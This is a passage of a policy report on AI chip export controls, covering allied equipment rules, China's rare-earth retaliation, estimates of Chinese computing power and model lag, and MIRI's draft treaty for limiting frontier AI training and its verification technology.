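In 2022 the United States could restrict its own equipment makers immediately, but it needed help from the Netherlands and Japan. Although each of the three countries can obstruct a new advanced chip factory, American and Japanese companies sell competing machines for many manufacturing steps. If only the American companies withdrew from China, Japan's Tokyo Electron could take some of their customers.

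Under American pressure, the Netherlands had withheld ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China since 2019. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a wider agreement, which they did not publish. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer features by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules named China.

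Both governments adopted weaker controls than America did. Their rules came nine to eleven months after America's, and ASML could use some existing licences until the end of 2023. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in the meantime. The Netherlands did not add older immersion machines to its control list until September 2024, although a factory can use them to make quite advanced chips by exposing each layer several times. The Dutch government also let ASML keep servicing many of the machines it had sold. Neither country copied America's ban on helping advanced Chinese factories or its long list of restricted Chinese companies.

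The Netherlands and Japan had commercial reasons for caution. China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, partly because of the stockpiling. Japan also feared retaliation, and in 2024 Toyota reportedly warned its government that China might cut off minerals for car production if Japan tightened its controls again. These incentives fit the simple inequality for supplier states, because both countries gave up large profits (a high π) to prevent a harm that they considered smaller than the United States did (a low S).

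Washington could raise the penalty for selling, F, because ASML and Tokyo Electron both use American technology. The December 2024 equipment rule applied to machines made in many foreign countries, but BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it expected to run their own adequate controls. The exemption was both an incentive to cooperate and an implied threat, since BIS could remove it. The Dutch and Japanese governments prefer to write their own rules, which helps explain why the threat worked and why it caused resentment.

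Members of Congress have proposed going further. The MATCH Act would press allies to align their equipment controls with America's by a deadline, and would extend American rules to their companies if they did not. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to include a way to confirm their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China, much as it has over arms sales. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over rented computing, and Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it into a defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. The January 2026 conditions for H200 sales include a similar idea.

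The most aggressive of these proposals for allies would repeat the American approach to the Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, when European governments told their companies to ignore Washington. ASML would find a similar order harder to ignore, because some of its essential parts come from the United States. But the order would also give ASML's customers and suppliers a reason to develop machines without American parts, as European satellite makers did with satellites.

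### China's own chokepoint

China has answered the chip controls with controls on minerals. In December 2024, a day after the American rule on memory and chipmaking equipment, it generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its controls on rare earths proved more effective. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs sharply, China began to require export licences for seven of the 17 rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets stay strong at high temperatures. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week in May.

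That September the United States tried to close a gap in its Entity List that let unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies keep buying American goods. What became known as the affiliates rule would automatically apply the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). This could have affected thousands of companies.

One of them was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars with a listed Chinese owner. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at the company, citing concerns about its management, and China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. European and Japanese carmakers soon ran short of parts that cost very little each. The Netherlands suspended its intervention in November. A shortage of simple chips can stop a production line, so the Netherlands was vulnerable even though it has a near-veto over advanced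 chip factories.

On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls. They added five elements and processing technology, and for the first time covered goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long claimed similar powers over foreign chips. China also said it would review applications case by case when the materials were for making advanced chips. This threatened the supply chain that the American controls rely on, including the Dutch and Japanese equipment makers.

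Three weeks later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China paused the October controls for a year, and the United States paused the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025, with the rule due to return automatically a year later. As the expiry date arrived, both governments extended their pauses by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended by two months its suspension of a ban on selling dual-use goods to certain American organisations, though exporters still have to apply for licences. Global Times' *China extends suspension of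 dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes a separate extension of the suspension covering gallium and similar materials.

| Measure | Imposed by | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | United States | In force, with licences possible for H200s |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | United States | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
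| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | China | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | China | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| General ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, December 2024 | China | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for American military users, December 2024 | China | In force |

The truce mainly stopped each side from adding to its controls. The United States kept its restrictions on the best chips and on chipmaking equipment, and China kept the licensing system that had already caused shortages. Each government can still slow the other's supplies, without announcing anything, by taking longer to process license applications.

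China's rare earth controls take effect faster than America's chip controls. A car factory without magnets stops when its stocks run out, which may take only weeks, while a developer without new AI chips can keep using its old ones and falls behind gradually. China's controls are therefore better for forcing a quick concession, and America's for a long contest. China's position may also be easier to erode. Other countries know how to process rare earths and have lacked mainly the money and willingness to compete with cheap Chinese supply, whereas ASML still has no rival in EUV. But new processing plants take years to build, and until they open China can interrupt industries much larger than AI.

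Mutual dependence hasn't completely stopped the United States from tightening its chip controls. It issued the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, only a week after the two governments had extended the truce. China still announced on 24 November that it would extend the pause in its export controls on gallium and similar materials. Chinese leaders may have tolerated the rule because it didn't remove any goods from China, or because they wanted to protect the wider trade talks. The threat of retaliation seems to deter some measures much more than others. The affiliates rule would have disrupted thousands of ordinary businesses, whereas the remote-access rule mostly affects a few large technology companies and the firms that rent computing power to them.

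Retaliation also puts pressure on the supplier coalition. Japanese and European manufacturers need Chinese magnets, but their governments took no part in the truce talks between Trump and Xi. A country asked to tighten its equipment controls would lose sales, and China might punish its carmakers while the United States negotiates relief for itself. If Washington wants the Netherlands and Japan to go further, it may have to share stocks of rare earths with them or help pay for new processing plants.

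## What the chip controls have done to China's computing power and AI models

After four years of chip controls, China is far behind the United States in computing power and chipmaking, but its best public AI models trail America's by only a few months. People who disagree about whether the controls worked are often judging them by different outcomes.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more than that, and the Chinese share had been falling.

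The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought openly. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and both quantities are large. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled through 2025, or roughly a third of China's total.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to count everything, including rented chips.

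| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk simulated their number using ranges for known projects, such as the ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. A companion article worked backwards from what Chinese developers need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk still considers the total accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

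A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant the usual 16-bit training format, that is about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, which is reasonably close.

China's share of the world total is therefore about 5% if we count only chips bought openly, and about 14% if we use ChinaTalk's total. Epoch AI's count from customs and production data puts about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. The United States has roughly ten times as much computing power as China, though the true ratio could easily be seven or fifteen.

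The largest single sites differ by a similar factor. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates Horinger's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on company disclosures and satellite images of the cooling equipment. At the speeds used earlier in this report, 81,000 H100s could still finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Huawei's chips would probably take longer, because their software wastes more of their rated speed.

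### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

By the end of 2025 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip is also much weaker. In H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it would reach only 6%.

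Chinese chips are weaker partly because China's SMIC lacks EUV lithography machines. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's best 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

The number of chips, however, depends mostly on memory. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for the 1.5 million chips comes from:

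- About 750,000 chips use slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. Huawei designed this version for the part of inference that needs the least memory speed.
- About 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung that Huawei had stockpiled, or HBM smuggled in 2025.
- About 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, nearly all of it from CXMT.
- About 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

If Huawei had only the Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2026 would be about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's.

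Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American memory controls of December 2024 took effect. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. The stockpile has so far hidden much of the controls' effect, so Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 is a poor guide to how well they work. Huawei's growth in those years depended partly on buying foreign parts. Besides the memory, many of the logic dies in its 2025 chips reportedly came from TSMC.

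Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for some jobs than their peak arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory speed per dollar, so Huawei's chip compares better for inference. Huawei also makes up for its weaker chips by connecting 384 of them into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack.

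Software is a harder problem for training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. There have been signs of improvement since. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training runs. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim among others. If Meituan's claim is right, Chinese hardware can now support very large training runs, though they may be slow and expensive.

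### How far behind the models are

By the newest measurement, the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) is about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

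By Raschka's measure, the same model lagged by only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears and then drops, so figures from release day understate the typical lag.

| Date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, general ability | 130 days at release |
| Mid-2026 | Kimi K3, general ability | 95 days at release |
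| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of task completed | about 4.4 months |
| Most of 2025 | Open-weight models, cyberattack skills | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |

The task-length figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The cyberattack figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

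Records going back to 2022 mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, and the early open-weight leaders, such as Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, were American. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the years since 2022 into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and models that act as agents. It finds that in each era, open-weight models took half as long to catch up with the first closed model as they had in the era before. It also finds that the gap repeatedly widens when a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new method and narrows as the others work out what it did. A measurement taken just after a jump will therefore look worse for China than one taken a few months later.

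Some writers give the gap as a percentage of a test score, which is much harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. But in July the British and American governments had tested Kimi K3's hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), and it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

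After trailing by 44 percentage points on the July test, Moonshot came much closer with its next model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this model matched Anthropic's June model on three new tests of hacking across whole computer networks. Moonshot released its model in October and published the weights in November, four to five months after Anthropic's. These tests differ from the July one, but when models improve this fast, a large difference in scores can amount to a lag of a few months.

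The true lag may be longer or shorter than the measured one. Raschka's comparison includes only public models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. It also leaves out any Chinese model whose weights are secret. The outlook is disputed. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese hardware and a crackdown on copying from American models.

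### Why a tenfold gap can mean less than a year

Mozilla converted a gap in task length into a gap in time. Closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and the length of task they can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. The same method works for computing power, once we allow for better algorithms.

*Effective compute* is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If new methods need only a sixth as many operations to reach a given ability, a run of 10²⁵ operations does the work of 6×10²⁵ under the old methods. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by the same factor each year, and a follower always has a fixed fraction of it. The follower then reaches each level after this delay, in years:

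delay = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Researchers can estimate this by placing many models on one scale of ability, as Epoch AI does, and statistically separating the improvement due to extra training compute from that due to better software. Assuming hardware adds another factor of two, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A tenfold gap then amounts to log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years of growth, or about 11 months.

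| Compute gap | Delay at 4-fold yearly growth | Delay at 12-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 11 months |
| 25 times | 28 months | 16 months |
| 100 times | 40 months | 22 months |

Widening the gap in computing power from tenfold to hundredfold only doubles the delay. The same controls also cause a shorter delay when progress is faster.

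The twofold figure for hardware is, if anything, low. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Using 2.5 would shorten the delay from 11 months to 10. In the worked case, algorithms account for 72% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which is within the rough guess of 60% to 80% in *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay.

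Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI abilities in recent years. He says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Since he says "most" and not "all", the very strongest models may have used more.

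Some of the progress comes after the first, main stage of training. In an example from Kaplan, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The company had improved the later stage, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic staff have clarified that the limit of 10²⁶ operations includes this later stage.

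A tenfold gap in national computing power need not mean a tenfold gap in the largest training run, because several competing American developers split the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. If a frontier model needs around 10²⁶ operations, a well-funded Chinese developer can assemble enough chips to train one, but it will have fewer left for experiments and for serving users.

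### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula predicts that a tenfold compute gap would produce a lag of 11 months, but Raschka measured a lag of about three. At twelvefold yearly growth, his figure of 93 days corresponds to a compute gap of only 1.9 times, and AISI's estimate of about five months corresponds to 2.8 times. Either Chinese developers have much more usable compute than the national totals suggest, or some of the formula's assumptions are wrong.

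The least realistic assumption is that the follower gets every new algorithm immediately, without doing the research itself. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. In this model, a country working alone with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would make software progress 2.8 times more slowly. Its methods would become about 1.9 times as efficient each year, while the leader's would become six times as efficient. The delay would grow from 11 months to 17 after one year, and would keep growing.

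The measured lag has shrunk instead, so methods must be spreading quickly from American to Chinese developers, or Chinese developers must be unusually good at finding their own. Both are probably happening, because Chinese firms have a strong reason to use compute efficiently and researchers everywhere read the same papers.

Another assumption is that a new algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help more as runs get larger. In his invented example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the benefit rose steadily between those sizes, making a run ten times smaller would reduce the efficiency gain by a factor of about 1.3, adding a little over a month to the delay. Several such methods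 would add more. This makes the short measured lag even harder to explain by compute alone.

Copying from American models probably explains some of Chinese labs' progress. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, and it requires access to the stronger model's service but not its chips. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts thought this wasn't the only explanation. Distillation can bring a developer close to the leader but not ahead, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

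The comparison may also overstate the ability of Chinese models. If a developer trains for the skills that popular tests measure, its model can match an older American one on the index and still be worse at other work. The longer lag in cyberattack skills fits this explanation, but it could also arise because compute matters more for those skills than for others.

### Did the controls cause the gap?

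The best evidence that the controls have worked concerns chips. Epoch AI attributes SMIC's difficulty with denser transistors to restrictions on lithography machines. It also finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Buyers have paid smugglers for hundreds of thousands of chips, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic ones were as good. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

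Three million H200s would roughly double ChinaTalk's total. By the formula, halving the compute gap would shorten the delay by a little over three months, which is as long as the whole lag that Raschka measured.

Others think the controls have mainly sped up China's self-reliance. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has an interest in saying this, and its output that year depended heavily on foreign memory. Still, the controls could plausibly help Huawei improve its software. As Epoch AI describes it, they push Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, the developers find faults in the software, and Huawei fixes them. Nvidia's software improved in a similar way. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun and that Huawei's software is still years behind.

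A third view, that the controls matter little because algorithms drive most progress and the models are close anyway, understates the importance of compute. Kaplan's figures support the claim about algorithms, but he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and better algorithms usually come from experiments on large clusters. A country with less compute can keep up while others publish or leak their methods, but it would do worse if they stopped.

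Several other things could have produced the same numbers:

- **Money.** China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. They might have bought far fewer chips even in a free market. But the cause also runs the other way, because a company that lacks chips can't serve as many paying customers.
- **Stockpiles.** Foreign memory bought before December 2024 kept Huawei's production up for two years.
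- **Legal sales.** Chinese buyers got about 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s under earlier versions of the rules, by ChinaTalk's figures. Some of China's recent models may owe more to these than to Huawei.
- **Rented chips.** These make up over a third of ChinaTalk's total, and American rules on chip exports barely touched them until November 2026.

If Chinese firms couldn't have afforded many more chips anyway, the controls account for less of the gap in computing power than they appear to. But the small lag in Chinese models could understate the effect of tighter controls if stockpiled and rented chips have kept China's developers supplied.

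The controls probably account for much of China's gap in chipmaking, since China could not have bought an EUV machine at any price. They probably account for a good part of the compute gap too, but nobody has separated their effect from that of money. They seem to have set back the quality of China's best models by a few months at most. Model rankings don't show how much the controls limit the number of users China can serve.

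Chip prices are the simplest test of whether Chinese firms lack chips or money. If they pay far more than American firms for the same chip, they have the money and the controls are stopping them, but if the premium is small, demand is the limit. The H200 sales that Washington began to consider in January 2026 offer a similar test, because firms short of chips should buy all they can get, and their models should then catch up within a year or so. Researchers could measure the role of distillation by checking whether Chinese models fall further behind after American companies block suspicious accounts. Records of how much compute Chinese developers used for each model would show how much of their progress came from efficiency.

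The effect of the controls should be easier to judge in 2027 than in any year so far, because the foreign memory will have run out and the rule on rented chips will be in force. If Chinese models are still three months behind at the end of 2027, even though Chinese compute has fallen further behind, it will be hard to argue that chip controls do much to hold back a rival's best models. If the lag has grown towards a year, the earlier leaks were probably hiding the controls' effect.

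## Engineering and treaty studies: could the same supply chain slow every frontier developer?

Stopping chip sales to China does little to slow AI as a whole. As long as AI chips are scarce, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy goes to another customer, usually an American one. To slow every frontier developer, governments would have to limit the companies that already have the most chips.

The United States could not slow every frontier developer alone for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that if American companies paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Based on Raschka's measurement of open-weight models in December 2026, it would take closer to three months. The draft treaty therefore begins with an agreement between the United States and China, which would then press other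 countries to join.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published the draft. MIRI believes that using anything like today's methods to build superintelligence (AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task) would probably lead to human extinction, and that learning to build it safely could take decades.

### How the draft treaty would work

The United States and China would form an executive council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. The central rule would limit the number of operations in a training run.

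| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No reporting or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

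These limits are strict. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations as the ban allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. MIRI set the limit low because nobody can predict how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will get more out of each operation. People could still use existing models.

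To enforce the training limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. The country would register the type, number and location of the chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them.

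The number 16 follows from the training limits. At the fairly optimistic speeds MIRI assumes, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold but would be a very slow way to break the ban. MIRI thinks governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

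Inspectors would follow new chips from the production of their logic and high-bandwidth memory to the data centre. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. A country that left the treaty could use its existing chips for only a few years, but could keep making new ones if it had the machines. Taiwan's status complicates this plan, because TSMC makes most of the chips. MIRI suggests copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

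The treaty would also restrict research into better general training methods, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Otherwise developers could train more capable models every year within a fixed limit on operations. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to follow. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million.

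If a member suspected a secret project, it could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The two governments would then have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and threats. The draft allows members to respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

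The treaty's greatest weakness is how quickly a country could break out of it. The 30,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about a day. A government that expelled the inspectors could use its own declared data centres. MIRI estimates that if countries scrapped their chips and the factories that make them instead, breaking out might take a decade or more. Its plan lets countries keep the chips so that people can continue to benefit from current AI.

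### What inspectors could check today

Two reviews have rated the readiness of the technology that such a treaty would need. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses ratings of high, medium or low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. Both are expert judgements based on published work, and neither involved testing equipment.

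| Check | 2025 rating | 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High | Deployable now |
| Spotting new chip plants | High | Deployable now |
| Tracking chips from the factory | High | Near term |
| Inspecting chip plants | Medium | Near term for full control of production |
| Confirming a chip's location remotely | Low | Near term in software, research needed for secure hardware |
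| Recognising AI training from outside the chip | High | Deployable now if the operator cooperates, near term otherwise |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Low | Research needed |
| Proving what a training run did | Not rated separately | Research needed |
| Requiring several governments to authorise a run | Not rated | Speculative |

The methods that are ready mostly involve people, paperwork and cameras. Inspectors already know how to visit buildings and count equipment. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites. A chip registry would identify each chip and record every change of owner, which is mainly an administrative task.

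A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer returns within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could answer the questions. The 2025 review gave hardware-based location tracking a low rating, perhaps because the rating was for more secure equipment.

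**Training or inference.** Chips training a model exchange far more data than chips running one, and they use power and memory differently. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that accuracy, false alarms would still outnumber real violations if violations were rare. If a data centre ran 10,000 jobs, ten of which broke the rules, and the software erred 5% of the time in both directions, it would flag nine or ten of the violations along with about 500 permitted jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when an operator is trying to hide something.

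MIRI's draft suggests a simpler option, connecting chips with cables too slow for large-scale training. Inspectors could then check the cables without reading anyone's code. This would partly avoid the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified, in which effective checks expose too many secrets. But researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so slow cables may not prevent large-scale training for long.

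The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to stop an owner from changing the count. Proposals for secure counters include a second processor, in a sealed case, that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. Another design puts 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had such features.

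Repeating part of a training run could show that a developer used the data and number of operations it declared. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals. An inspector would choose a stretch between two copies, rerun it on a computer both sides trust, and check that the result matches the later copy. Researchers have described such methods but have not yet made them efficient and secure enough for a treaty.

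A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to begin with inspectors in data centres. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear seals do, because preventing it entirely is too high a standard. Under MIRI's draft, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't monitor well enough. This rule makes a treaty possible before the better technology exists, but much more expensive.

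### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many proposals for AI borrow from nuclear inspections and export controls. AI is easier to control in some respects and harder in others.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the key goods | 6 to 59 for each dual-use item | 1 to 3 at many steps | AI |
| Size of the activity | A small centrifuge plant fits in a cafeteria | A training cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts | AI |
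| Civilian uses | Mainly electricity | Almost any office or research work | Nuclear |
| Making another | Each bomb needs more fissile material | Copying a file is almost free | Nuclear |
| Proving disarmament | Inspectors can account for warheads and material | No one can prove that every copy is gone | Nuclear |

Belfield's count of manufacturers is a good argument that governments could control the supply of chips more tightly than that of nuclear equipment. But controlling fissile material makes every bomb equally hard to build, while controlling chips mainly makes it hard to create the first copy of a model.

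In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards would mean monitoring very small clusters. A few chips can run a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. Even a government that had honestly deleted such a model could not prove it to a rival.

Even under the draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s, anyone could run a model with a trillion one-byte weights without registering the chips, because their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory is enough to hold it. MIRI considered this acceptable because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence.

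That judgement now looks out of date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a treaty would have to govern how people run the best existing models as well as how they train new ones. Its enforcers could monitor models that companies keep on their own servers, but they would have much less control over any whose weights are already public.

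Treaties in which leading states limited themselves are closer precedents for slowing every AI developer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships. The limits in the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to remove more than 4,000 warheads each. Those governments could see ships and missiles, and they could learn a great deal about the other side's strength by counting the ones that remained. They would learn less from counting chips, because a country with better algorithms can do more with the same number.

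### Supplying chips in exchange for rules

Making access to chips or cloud time conditional on audits or safety rules could change how developers build AI as well as slow them down. Most developers would accept such conditions as long as complying was less of a burden than losing access.

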